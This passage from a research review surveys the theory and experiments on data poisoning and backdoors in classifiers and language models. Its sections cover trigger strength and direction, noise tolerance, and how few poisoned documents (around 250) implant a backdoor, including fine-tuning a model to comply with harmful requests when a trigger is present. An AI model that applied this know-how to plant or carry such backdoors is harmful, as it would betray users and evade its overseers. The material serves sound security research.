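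The bound on the number of poisoned examples is very loose. For a linear classifier with 1,000 features, a 95% attack success rate and a 1% chance of failure, it is roughly 20,000, ignoring constants. In the worked calculation, 26 were enough to change the typical answer. The numbers differ partly because Manoj and Blum's guarantee covers every learner that reaches zero training error, including one that memorizes as many poisoned examples as it can before it generalizes, while the minimum-norm rule favours the shared trigger from the start.

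A linear classifier with d features has a capacity of at least d − s when clean inputs lie in a space of s dimensions. For example, if images have 1,000 pixels and 100 of them are always black in clean images, the capacity is at least 100. The classifier can give those 100 pixels any weights without changing its output on clean images, because it multiplies those weights by zero.

The capacity can also be zero. Manoj and Blum considered linear classifiers on data that fill a convex region, such as a ball. If two linear classifiers agree on all clean inputs except for a set of probability zero, they must agree everywhere inside the region. An attacker then has no inputs whose labels the learner could change without losing accuracy on clean inputs.

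An attacker can also exploit spare capacity without an unused feature if the learner is more flexible than the task requires. In another of their examples, the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, so clean data cover the whole space. The correct classifier switches between the two classes s times, and the learner may use up to d switches. The learner can then memorize a false label at a single point by switching just before that point and back just after. Each false label uses two switches, so the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down.

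An attacker doesn't have to know which directions are unused, because a random direction in a large space is nearly at right angles to any much smaller subspace. If clean data occupy 100 of one million dimensions, only about 1% of the length of a random trigger lies within those 100. Manoj and Blum proved that a random direction works as a trigger once d is at least of order s log(s/δ)/γ², where γ is the margin, the smallest distance between a clean input and the boundary between the classes.

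Limiting the classifier's weights provides some protection, because a short trigger can change the answer only if the classifier puts a large weight on it. Manoj and Blum showed that when the trigger is shorter than the margin and there are enough poisoned examples, a linear learner whose weights are no larger than the clean task requires cannot fit the whole training set with that margin. This failure reveals the corruption, but the learner must know the margin of the clean data to set the limit.

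The theory assumes that H contains a perfect classifier and that the learner minimizes training error. Its proof that the backdoor carries over to new triggered inputs relies on the VC dimension, which, as Manoj and Blum acknowledge, does not explain why neural networks generalize. The networks in the random-label experiment clearly had spare capacity, but the theorem doesn't establish how many poisoned examples it would take to exploit that capacity.

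### The size and direction of a trigger

Memorization capacity determines whether a backdoor is possible, but it counts all unused directions equally and excludes those that are almost unused. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023), Wang, Kundu and colleagues measured how well a backdoor works when clean data vary in every direction. They found that the poisoning rate, the size and direction of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data together determine its success.

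Their upper bounds show how the factors interact. Let ρ be the poisoning rate and E the model's average error on a mixture of clean and poisoned data like the one it trained on. Let h be the share of clean inputs that lie more than a quarter of the trigger's length from the average of their class, measured along the trigger's direction. (If the two classes differ, h is the larger share.) When error means the absolute difference from the ideal prediction, and the trigger is long enough relative to any part of the class difference that lies along it, the bounds are

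error on clean inputs ≤ (E + h)/(1 − ρ)

error on triggered inputs ≤ (E + h)/ρ

where an error on a triggered input means a failure to give the attacker's response. A small h means that clean inputs rarely stray as far as the trigger would move them, so the model can tell triggered inputs from clean ones. If E + h is 0.001 and the poisoning rate is 1%, the error on triggered inputs is at most 0.1. At a rate of one in a million, the bound is 1,000, which is useless because no error can exceed 1. Wang and colleagues left open when a backdoor can succeed as the poisoning rate approaches zero, the very case that matters most for web-scale data.

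When the poisoning rate is fixed and the clean data have a normal distribution, the best trigger of a given length points in the direction of least variance. Its squared length must be at least of order ln n for the attack to succeed, where n is now the size of the whole training set. The required length grows with n because success here means matching the error of a clean model. That error falls as the training set grows, so the overlap between clean and triggered inputs must shrink too. The growth is slow, since going from a thousand examples to a million doubles ln n and makes the required trigger about 1.4 times as long. If clean data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length along it will work.

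Their experiments broadly agree with this. In two dimensions, with 20% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor worked best when the trigger pointed in the direction of least variance, which was at right angles to the line between the two class averages. On CIFAR10 photographs, Wang and colleagues used a small square in the corner as the trigger and varied its brightness. At a brightness of 15 on a scale of 0 to 255, 87% of triggered images received the attacker's label, and at 30, 99% did.

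Wang and colleagues used the same trigger strength in training and at test time, and their results suggest that a stronger trigger is always better for the attacker. But an attacker may have little control over the trigger's strength at test time, for instance because a sticker on a stop sign can only be so large. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) therefore fixed the strength of the test trigger and varied the strength of the training trigger. They concluded that a stronger training trigger is not always better for the attacker.

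They studied regularized linear classifiers on two classes of normally distributed data, with the number of features in proportion to the number of examples. As the training trigger gets stronger, attack success first rises and then falls. For squared loss, the average weight on the trigger's direction has the form

weight = Aα/(B + Cα²)

where α is the strength of the training trigger and A, B and C are positive constants that do not depend on it. The worked calculation gives the same pattern. With 100 corrupted examples and r still equal to 100, a test trigger of length 1 shifts predictions by 0.19D if the training trigger has length 0.2. The shift is 0.5D for a training trigger of length 1 and falls to 0.1D for one of length 10. A faint trigger leaves most of the correction to the private parts. A very strong trigger makes the corrupted examples so easy to fit that a small weight is enough,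 and this small weight has little effect when the test trigger is weaker. Flynn and colleagues proved that a finite peak also occurs for other common losses, including the logistic loss often used to train classifiers.

Accuracy on clean inputs rises with the strength of the training trigger. Poisoned examples have the content of one class and the label of the other, so they weaken the weights on genuine differences between the classes. A stronger trigger accounts for the false labels by itself and leaves those weights closer to what clean data would produce. This improves accuracy only because the training set is finite, which causes random errors in the learned weights. These errors add noise to every prediction, and a stronger genuine signal is easier to distinguish from that noise. In a calculation based on two classes of CIFAR10 photographs, the noise made up about a fifth of the variance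 in the model's scores.

For a given strength, the most damaging direction was again the one in which clean data vary least. Flynn and colleagues proved this for squared loss when the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes. They then poisoned 5% of the training data of ResNet-18, a standard image network, and saw all three patterns: the peak in attack success, the rise in clean accuracy and the advantage of low-variance directions. The agreement with the theory is encouraging, but the experiment covers one network and two classes, and a 5% poisoning rate is very high for pretraining data.

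A single poisoned example may be enough if the attacker can also make the test trigger as strong as necessary. In the worked calculation, one example can change the answer if its trigger is longer than its private part. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one sufficiently strong example can implant a backdoor in a linear model or, under further conditions, in a wide multi-layer network. The attacker doesn't need to see the clean data but must know some general facts about it and the training procedure.

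How strong the trigger must be again depends on whether clean data use its direction. If they don't, the strength needed to backdoor a linear classifier does not depend on the number of clean examples. The poisoned model also gives the same predictions as a clean one on all clean inputs, because the poisoned and clean parts of its weights never interact. If clean data do use the direction, the strength that guarantees success grows roughly in proportion to the number of clean examples. Peinemann and colleagues found that much weaker triggers were enough in their experiments, but they did not study whether a filter would catch the poisoned example. An input so unlike the others might be easy to find.

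### Why spare directions serve both noise and triggers

The weak directions that make overfitting benign in Bartlett and colleagues' theorem are also the ones where a trigger needs the fewest corrupted examples. The earlier example had 1,000 training examples, 10 strong directions with variance 1, and one million weak directions with variance one millionth each. The private part of an example consists of its weak features, whose total squared length r is about 1. Suppose an attacker uses a trigger of length 0.2, about 6% of the length of a typical input. Along a weak direction, the threshold (r + nλ)/t is (1 + 0.001)/0.04, or about 25 corrupted examples. Along a strong direction, it is (1 + 1,000)/0.04, or about 25,000, which is 25 times the number of clean examples.

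The same trigger is 200 standard deviations long in the weak direction but only 0.2 in the strong one. No clean example resembles it in the weak direction, so the clean data barely constrain how the model responds to it. In this same model, fitting every random error raised the squared error by only about 1% of the noise variance. A training set can therefore satisfy the conditions for benign overfitting and still leave the model open to a backdoor.

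Whether memorizing corrupted examples is harmless or implants a backdoor depends on how the examples are arranged. The corrections for independent errors are spread over the weak directions. When the examples share a trigger, the corrections concentrate on one of those directions, and anyone who knows the trigger can supply an input that points along it.

Removing the spare capacity would protect against backdoors but also limit what the model can learn. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) studies kernel regression as a model of very wide networks. It proves that penalizing how sharply the loss responds to changes in the input makes poisoning less effective but unavoidably reduces the model's ability to fit its data. If Feldman is right that accurate models must memorize rare cases, some of that lost ability would have been useful.

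Better generalization may not protect against triggers as it does against isolated memorization. In *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, Bombari and Mondelli (2023) proved that two simplified models of neural networks memorize irrelevant features less as they generalize better. But their theorem concerns features that are uncorrelated with the task. Poisoned examples create a correlation between the trigger and the planted response, which a model that is good at finding patterns can learn.

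### Learned features, training order and language

A linear model can only reweight the features it receives, whereas a neural network can build a new feature that detects the trigger. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) studies how much this helps an attacker by comparing a linear classifier with a single artificial neuron that can also respond to the square of one learned feature. In the linear model, the required trigger strength grows in proportion to 1/√ρ as the poisoning rate ρ falls, which matches the worked calculation for the case where clean data vary along the trigger. With the learned feature, it grows in proportion to 1/ρ^(1/4), so cutting the poisoning rate by a factor of 100 requires a trigger about 3 times as strong, compared with 10 times in the linear model.

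The neuron gains this advantage because its response to a trigger grows with the square of the trigger's strength, and training on a stronger trigger makes the response stronger. In a test on handwritten digits with a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack success rate was 97% with the learned feature and 15% without it, at the same trigger strength. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed in either case. Estimates of risk based on linear models may therefore be too low.

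Seddik and Seddik present their result as a possible mechanism for the near-constant poison count in language models, but it explains only part of that pattern. Their analysis treats training data as unlimited, so it can describe poisoning rates but not counts. If a training set grew 10,000-fold while the number of poisoned examples stayed the same, their formula would still require a trigger ten times as strong. The main analysis also fixes the learned feature at its ideal direction instead of training it. When they trained the direction as well, its overlap with the trigger reached 60–95% of the maximum. Their formula again makes low-variance directions the easiest for the attacker to use, although they state the opposite in their commentary.

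These theories also leave out the order of training. They solve for the weights that best fit a whole data set at once, but a language model pretrains on batches and may see each document only once. The effect of a poisoned document could fade during the clean batches that follow, and poisoned documents that arrive close together could have a different effect from the same number spread over the whole run. Post-training then changes the weights again using different data. A formula for the final fit to one fixed data set cannot predict whether a backdoor would survive later training.

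Most of these theoretical models also differ from language models in how they represent triggers and responses. The trigger is a fixed vector added to a list of numbers, and the response is one of two classes. A phrase in a document has no such fixed direction. The network turns it into internal features that depend on the surrounding words and change during training, so nobody can tell in advance how much clean text varies along the trigger. A rare phrase may also be made up of common words that each appear in millions of clean documents. The planted response can be a long passage, which the language model has to produce one token at a time.

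Wang and colleagues extended their theory to generative models and proved that a trigger still works at any strength if clean inputs do not vary along its direction. They experimented with an image generator that draws handwritten digits on request. They added an eleventh request to its training data and paired it with pictures of a 7 with a small square in the corner. The generator learned to draw these pictures on that request and still drew the ordinary digits well. The new request never occurred in clean data, so the experiment met the theorem's condition by design. Whether a trigger phrase in a web-scale corpus meets the condition, even approximately, has to be tested empirically.

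## Experiments with random noise and wrong labels

In theory, corrupted examples that have nothing in common should do little harm. Experiments on image classifiers and language models mostly support this, but corruption that looks harmless by one measure may still do harm. A model may do as well on clean data as it would have without the corruption. It may do somewhat worse at everything because it used training time or parameters on useless material. Or it may learn a specific wrong response, as with a backdoor.

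### Random and biased label errors

In the random-label experiment of 2016, each random label replaced a correct one, so the steady rise in error could have come from the wrong labels or from having fewer correct ones. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) kept every correct label and added randomly labelled copies of the images. With 100 random labels for each correct one, a network still classified 91% of new handwritten digits correctly. On CIFAR10 photographs, accuracy was about 85% with ten random labels for each correct one.

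With ten classes, a random label is right one time in ten, so about 11 of the 101 labels that a typical digit received were right, and each of the nine wrong classes received about 10. The networks could learn from this narrow lead because the wrong labels roughly cancelled out, but the signal was faint, so they needed more data. To reach 90% accuracy on digits, they needed about 2,000 correct labels with ten random labels per correct one, and about 10,000 with fifty.

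*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the theoretical limit on label noise when every wrong class is equally likely. With K classes and unlimited data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as the chance of a wrong label is below (K − 1)/K. For ten classes the limit is 90%, and the hardest digit experiment was just under it, with about 89% of labels wrong.

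Real errors are rarely spread so evenly. Rolnick and colleagues therefore added 20 noisy labels for each correct one and made some false labels more common than others. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform errors until the most common false label was almost as common as the true one, and then it fell. The networks could tolerate a huge number of errors if the true label stayed slightly more common than any false label. Trigger-linked corruption can remove that margin with very few examples. If every marked email in a training set has the same false label, the true label never appears among marked emails, even if they make up a millionth of the data.

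The drop in accuracy on CIFAR10 also depended on which images were randomly labelled. When they came from CIFAR100, a related collection with different classes, accuracy fell only about half as much. When they were white noise, it didn't fall at any noise level tested. A network can easily tell white noise from a photograph, so what it learns about the noise need not affect how it classifies photographs.

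### Gibberish in a language model's training data

The gibberish experiment by Ru and colleagues was a similar test on text. They trained models with the size and design of GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Random tokens made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. They drew most of these tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of about 50,000, but made around 100 tokens more common, as in real garbled web pages.

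The 1% rise in loss on clean text occurred at the highest noise level, after 300,000 training steps. With 5% noise, the rise was only about 0.2%. The differences were even smaller between models trained on the same amount of clean text. A larger model, with 774 million parameters, had a loss after 100,000 steps of 2.83 with 5% noise and 2.82 without. The smaller models trained with noise did better on text from arXiv and Wikipedia than the one trained without it, for reasons that remain unclear.

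Ru and colleagues also tested whether the models' internal features were still useful. They froze each model and trained a linear classifier on its features for each of four tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive. Average accuracy was 71.2% for the clean model and between 71.1% and 71.3% for the three models trained on random tokens.

The 1.5% drop in accuracy that they report was measured on another model, whose training data contained 5% "Gaussian" noise. Nearly all the tokens in this noise came from a band of about 2,000 in the middle of the vocabulary, which makes it easier to learn than uniform noise. A model that learns only the band can reduce its loss on the noise to about 7.6, while its loss on uniform noise can't fall far below 10.8. As Ru and colleagues had predicted, the Gaussian model had a lower loss on clean text than the model trained with 5% uniform noise.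 But a linear classifier trained on the Gaussian model's features averaged only 69.8% accuracy.

When they replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network, the gap vanished: the Gaussian model scored 71.1% and the clean one 71.0%. The features apparently still contained the information, but in a form that a linear classifier could not use as well. They did only one pretraining run for each kind of noise, so chance may account for part of the drop. Still, the drop is a reason not to judge damage by clean loss alone.

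### Why separable noise does little harm

Ru and colleagues explain the small rise in loss with a proof that rests on one main assumption, that noise and clean text never share a prefix. A prefix is everything that comes before the token the model has to predict. If the assumption holds, the prefix always reveals which kind of text the model is reading, so the right prediction for one never conflicts with the right prediction for the other. With a share α of noise, the training loss then splits neatly:

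loss on the mixture = (1 − α) × loss on clean text + α × loss on noise

A model gains from fitting the noise only if the second term falls by more than the first one rises. Let p_c and p_n be the typical probabilities (e to the power of minus the loss) that a model trained on clean text gives to the correct token in clean text and in noise. Suppose that lowering p_c by a small amount ε raises p_n by only ε/k. Noise then leaves the best possible model unchanged as long as

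α/(1 − α) ≤ k × p_n/p_c

For a loss of 2.9 on clean text and 10.8 on noise, p_c is about 2,700 times p_n. With 20% noise, k would have to be at least about 670. k should be large because random tokens offer so little to learn. Ru and colleagues measured values well above one. However, the proof concerns the best possible model, which training may not find.

The assumption always fails at the first token of a document, which has no prefix. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) added documents with shuffled word order to ordinary web text, using twice as much shuffled text as original text. Averaged over whole documents, a model with 330 million parameters predicted clean text better with this addition than without it, probably because shuffled documents still show which words tend to occur together. The advantage disappeared on the first token because nothing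 yet indicated whether the document was shuffled.

Trigger-linked documents are designed to break the assumption. Such a document can open with ordinary text, so its early prefixes also occur in clean documents, and only the trigger marks the change. After the trigger, the model can treat the document differently from clean text, as it does with a page of gibberish. But an attacker can easily add a trigger to an ordinary question, whereas nobody types a page of gibberish before one. The proof limits only the loss on clean text, which contains no prompts with triggers.

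### Whether models ignore noise or memorize it

The loss on gibberish fell slowly despite repeated exposure. By a rough count, training covered about 200 billion tokens, so with 5% noise the model saw each random sequence more than twenty times, yet it memorized little of the noise.

The model may still have learned something about the noise. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models with 160 million parameters on data in which 30% of the sequences were random. They examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight a transformer gives each earlier token. During training, the models increasingly attended from random tokens to earlier random tokens.

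Guo and colleagues conclude that the models were learning to predict noise from noise. But uniformly random tokens can't predict one another, so the models may instead have used the earlier tokens to recognize that they were reading noise, which they must do to keep it separate from clean text. Some of this attention was probably wasteful, though, since models that Guo and colleagues first trained briefly on structured artificial sequences later developed less of it and reached a lower loss on clean text.

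Image networks are much more likely to memorize errors, because developers often train them until they fit every label. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) gave wrong labels to between 1% and 10% of the images in several collections and trained networks to 100% training accuracy. The loss tended to curve far more sharply around the mislabelled images than around the others, meaning that a slight change to a mislabelled image altered the loss more abruptly. This fits the idea that the networks had memorized these images individually.

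A network can memorize an error only if the error stays the same between training steps. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-layer network trained on data with a weak signal and a lot of irrelevant content. It proves that ordinary training memorizes the irrelevant content and leaves a test error of at least 24%. If the algorithm instead flips a small, freshly chosen random share of the labels at every step, memorization stays limited and the network learns the signal. The training loss never becomes small, but the test error can approach zero. A language model that reads each page only once may benefit in a similar way, because a page of random text has one chance to affect its weights.

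### Junk text that resembles useful text

Random tokens are unusually easy to tell from language. Junk that looks like useful text can do much more damage, as Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) showed with invented biographies in *Physics of Language Models*. One eighth of their training text described people who each appeared 100 times. The other seven eighths described people from a separate pool of 100 million, most of whom appeared once or not at all.

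The junk cut the useful knowledge stored per parameter by up to a factor of 20. The model had seen the useful biographies just as often as a model trained without junk, and it had learned almost nothing about the people in the junk. The junk therefore did its damage mostly by slowing learning, which further training could largely repair. After 300 exposures to each useful biography, the model still stored only a third as much as a junk-free model did after 100. After 1,000 exposures, the gap had shrunk to a factor of 1.3.

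Junk that repeated facts about the same 1,000 people did no damage, even when it made up seven eighths of the text. Presumably the model learned those few facts early and had little left to gain from them. For the varied junk, Allen-Zhu and Li found a partial remedy, which was to put a special token at the start of every useful biography. This reduced the loss of stored knowledge from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and the loss vanished after 300 exposures. The token works much as a trigger does, by giving the model one shared feature that indicates how to treat the text that follows.

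The damage can jump suddenly as the share of junk grows. In experiments on mixtures of web text and artificial biographies, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that the amount a model learns from a small, knowledge-rich part of its data can change abruptly with the mixing ratio and the size of the model. One model could therefore tolerate a share of junk that severely harms a slightly smaller one.

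Larger models tolerate noise in their training data better. Mohri and colleagues took about 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text and added either shuffled documents, up to eight times the original amount, or strings of made-up words. With either addition, a model with 15 million parameters stayed worse than one trained on the original text alone, however long it trained. At 330 million parameters, the models trained with shuffled documents overtook the one trained without them after about 11 billion training tokens, except at the largest amount of shuffled text. The gap between models trained with and without made-up words also narrowed as models grew.

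Mohri and colleagues reproduce this pattern in a simple linear model with limited rank, which is the number of independent patterns the model can represent. If the data come from several tasks whose inputs don't overlap, a model with at least one unit of rank per task can fit them all without interference, while a model with a lower rank must lose some accuracy. Like the proof by Ru and colleagues, the result requires that the kind of data be identifiable from the input.

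### Noise levels at which harm appears

How much random noise is harmless depends largely on whether the noise is added to the clean text or replaces it. Guo and colleagues replaced part of the training text with random sequences and kept the total amount fixed, as a developer with a limited computing budget would have to. The table shows the loss on clean text for their model with 160 million parameters.

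| Share of random sequences | Loss after 10,000 steps | Loss after 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.627 | 3.506 |
| 10% | 3.659 | 3.529 |
| 30% | 3.719 | 3.582 |
| 50% | 3.818 | 3.656 |

After 10,000 steps, 10% noise had raised the loss by 0.9% and 50% noise by 5.3%. Most of this increase seems to come from the loss of the clean text that the noise replaced. A model trained for 20,000 steps on half noise trains on as much clean text as one trained for 10,000 steps on clean text. Their losses, 3.656 and 3.627, differ by less than 1%. By this rough comparison, the missing clean text accounts for about four fifths of the gap between the clean and half-noise models at 20,000 steps.

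Noise damages some abilities sooner than average loss suggests. Guo and colleagues also trained a billion-parameter model and tested it on LAMBADA, which measures how well a model predicts the last word of a passage from its broader context. Perplexity, which is e to the power of the loss, rose from 114 without noise to 130 with 5% noise and 160 with 15%. Accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell only from 62.7% to 61.6%, not much more than the variation between runs. These models were trained on fewer than two billion tokens, so the results may not hold for fully trained ones.

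Noise can also make training fail. Ru and colleagues saw no sign of this, but in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested harsher noise on models with up to 5.2 billion parameters, and some runs diverged, meaning the loss jumped and did not recover. They inserted random tokens inside ordinary documents, often drawing them from a set of only five because real noise, such as long hash codes, uses few distinct characters. Divergence was more likely with smaller sets of noise tokens, but which tokens the sets contained hardly mattered.

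With five noise tokens, none of 20 runs of a 540-million-parameter model diverged at 30% noise, and all of them did at 70%. Deeper models diverged more easily. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs at 5% noise, although no model diverged on clean data. QK-layernorm, a common technique that keeps the numbers inside the attention mechanism from growing too large, prevented every divergence in the 540-million-parameter model. In stable runs, more noise still raised the loss on clean text. Divergence wastes an expensive training run, but developers can see it happen, whereas they can't see a backdoor being implanted.

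The position of the errors also matters for models that reason step by step. According to *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), errors confined to the final token of the pretraining examples mainly affect a model's starting point for reinforcement learning and hardly change how much of that training it needs. Errors in every token build up along the chain, so they do the most damage to long reasoning.

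These thresholds all concern general performance. Whether a model learns a specific wrong response depends on how often the data pair a particular context with the wrong continuation, so the overall share of corrupted data is a poor predictor. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model would learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France from enough documents saying so, even though it can absorb large amounts of meaningless text. They did not test this, and none of the language-model experiments with random noise checked for a planted response.

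## Experiments that count how many poisoned documents are needed

Backdoor researchers want to know how much poisoned text an attacker would need to plant a backdoor. Earlier work on pretraining expressed this amount as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, considers an attacker who controls 0.1% of the training text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, more than most attackers could realistically place. Souly and colleagues instead asked whether a fixed number of documents is enough, whatever the size of the training set.

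### The 72 pretrained models

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a computing budget, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount, which gave eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, and they repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

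Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with the trigger and ended with several hundred random tokens. The design comes from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, which calls it a denial-of-service attack because anyone who gets the trigger into a model's input can make its output useless. The harm is modest, but researchers can measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is much harder to study at that stage, because the model has not yet learned to refuse them.

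Souly and colleagues measured success by having each model continue 300 passages of ordinary text, with and without the trigger at the end, and comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Gibberish has a high perplexity because each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. An increase of 50 in perplexity already meant noticeably worse text.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250. By the end of training on the 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, while the models still wrote normally without it. These documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

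### Count against rate

In this comparison, the larger models also read more clean text, so model size and the dilution of the poisoned documents increase together. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which might have offset the greater dilution. The runs on half and double the usual amount of text separate the two effects by varying the amount of clean text while keeping model size fixed.

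Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published curves that show when each backdoor formed. In the 600-million-parameter model, the trigger began to produce gibberish after training on about 150 to 250 poisoned documents. In the 2-billion-parameter model, it took about 100 to 200. These numbers barely changed across the three amounts of clean text. Poisoned documents appeared twice as often in the runs with 500 of them as in the runs with 250, yet in the two largest models the backdoor formed after nearly the same number. These results are better evidence that the count matters than the comparison across model sizes, although they cover only a fourfold range of clean text.

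The curves also show that the number of poisoned documents needed is only roughly constant across model sizes. The smallest model needed the most, and with 250 documents its perplexity rose by only about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 520 for the others. With 500 documents the difference disappeared. In the two largest models, the rise began after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the runs with 100 may have ended just before the attack would have worked. Souly and colleagues didn't test any number between 100 and 250.

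The researchers tested a second behaviour on Pythia, an open family of language models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. Starting from a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, they added documents that switched from English to German after a trigger. This is a more demanding test than making a model output gibberish, because the model still has to write sensible text. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% over 300 training steps. Attack success rates were similar for models that had seen the same number of poisoned documents, regardless of the poisoning rate.

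Another test used three checkpoints that had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of clean text. Each then trained only on poisoned batches at a fixed learning rate (the setting that controls how far each update moves the weights), and all three learned the backdoor within four batches. The amount of earlier clean training made little difference to how much poison they needed.

### Density, learning rate and precision

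In the Pythia experiments, the models needed more poisoned documents in total to learn the backdoor when the poisoned batches contained a higher share of them. A training step adjusts the weights once, using the average error over a batch of documents. Each batch held 1,024 documents, and Souly and colleagues poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the documents in some batches.

Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. Spreading 500 poisoned documents across 500 batches produces 500 updates, each starting from weights that the previous ones changed, whereas putting them all in one batch produces a single update. The hypothesis is untested, though it fits the result with fully poisoned batches, where four steps were enough but used about 4,000 documents. An attacker who scatters a few hundred documents across the web would rarely get two into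 the same batch, so the effect of grouping them should matter little in practice. It remains unclear whether the relevant count is of documents, tokens or training steps.

A high attack success rate alone doesn't show that a model has learned the intended trigger, because the model might respond to any strange phrase. Souly and colleagues therefore measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but different phrase on which the model behaves normally. This accuracy stayed high in the runs that mixed poisoned and clean data. It dropped somewhat after training on fully poisoned batches, although behaviour on inputs with no such phrase did not change. Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor either, as the backdoored Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the original on seven of them.

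The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained model to a task. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The data included equal numbers of harmful requests with the trigger, paired with compliant answers, and without it, paired with refusals. The rest was harmless instructions. When they increased the data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused all those without the trigger and 93% of those with a similar phrase.

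They fitted a formula to the Llama results, with n for the total number of examples and β for the number of poisoned ones:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to this formula, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate by only three or four. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could lead to a different equation, so the formula summarizes the range they tested and can't be extrapolated to web-scale corpora.

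GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that outsiders can fine-tune online, gave similar results. Souly and colleagues needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make it switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the training set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered much more than the size of the training set. Reducing it to a sixteenth of the highest setting raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

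Clean data could also matter when it came before the poison. When all the poison came at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, after many harmless examples, 100 poisoned examples were effective but 20 were not. When fewer harmless examples came first, less poison was enough. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but they suspect that the harmless training had moved the weights to a point where the backdoor was harder to learn.

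### Gibberish with and without a trigger

Random tokens without a trigger did little damage even when they made up 20% of a small model's training data. The obvious difference is the trigger, and next-token prediction explains why it should matter so much. If k poisoned documents follow the trigger with gibberish and c clean documents follow it with ordinary text, the ideal prediction is

probability of gibberish after the trigger = k/(k + c)

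If no clean document contains the trigger, c is zero and the probability is 1, so an ideal model would always write gibberish after the trigger, however much other clean text there is. Without the trigger, it would almost never write gibberish, because so few training documents contain any. Assuming 1,000 tokens per document, the largest model was trained on about 260 million documents, and only about one in a million of them turned into gibberish. The formula doesn't give the number of examples a real model needs to learn this behavior, so that number has to come from experiments.

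Comparing the two kinds of gibberish is still far from a controlled experiment. The two studies measured different things, and neither applied the other's measure to its own models. They also used models of different sizes and different kinds of document. The random-noise study trained its model repeatedly on entirely random sequences, whereas each document in the backdoor study began with ordinary text.

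Harm to a model's performance on clean text also follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on corrupted data and measured only how much their perplexity on clean text rose. The increase was roughly proportional to a power of the poisoning rate. They also proved that if the loss changes smoothly near the best clean model, the harm generally grows with the square of the rate, so cutting the rate to a tenth cuts the harm to a hundredth. Their measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time, so real training does not follow the square rule exactly. But even if harm shrank only in direct proportion to the rate, the 1% rise in loss at 20% noise would imply a rise of less than a hundred-thousandth of a percent at the rate in the 13-billion-parameter run. That is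 too small to detect, so 250 gibberish documents without a trigger should cause no visible harm.

The direct test would be to train the same model on 250 gibberish documents without the trigger, then measure its response to the trigger in the same way. Souly and colleagues did not run this control, and apparently no other published study has either. A stricter version would put a different odd phrase in each document, to separate the effect of a shared trigger from that of strange text in general.

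The runs with 100 poisoned documents used the same trigger and the same kind of gibberish, yet the trigger had no lasting effect, so its strangeness alone cannot explain the failures in runs with more documents. The backdoored models also continued ordinary passages normally, which shows that the gibberish had not spread to their other output. Gibberish without the trigger would be very unlikely to teach a model to respond to a phrase it had never seen, but the size of the difference between training on gibberish with and without the trigger remains an inference from theory and separate experiments.

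### Counts in later studies

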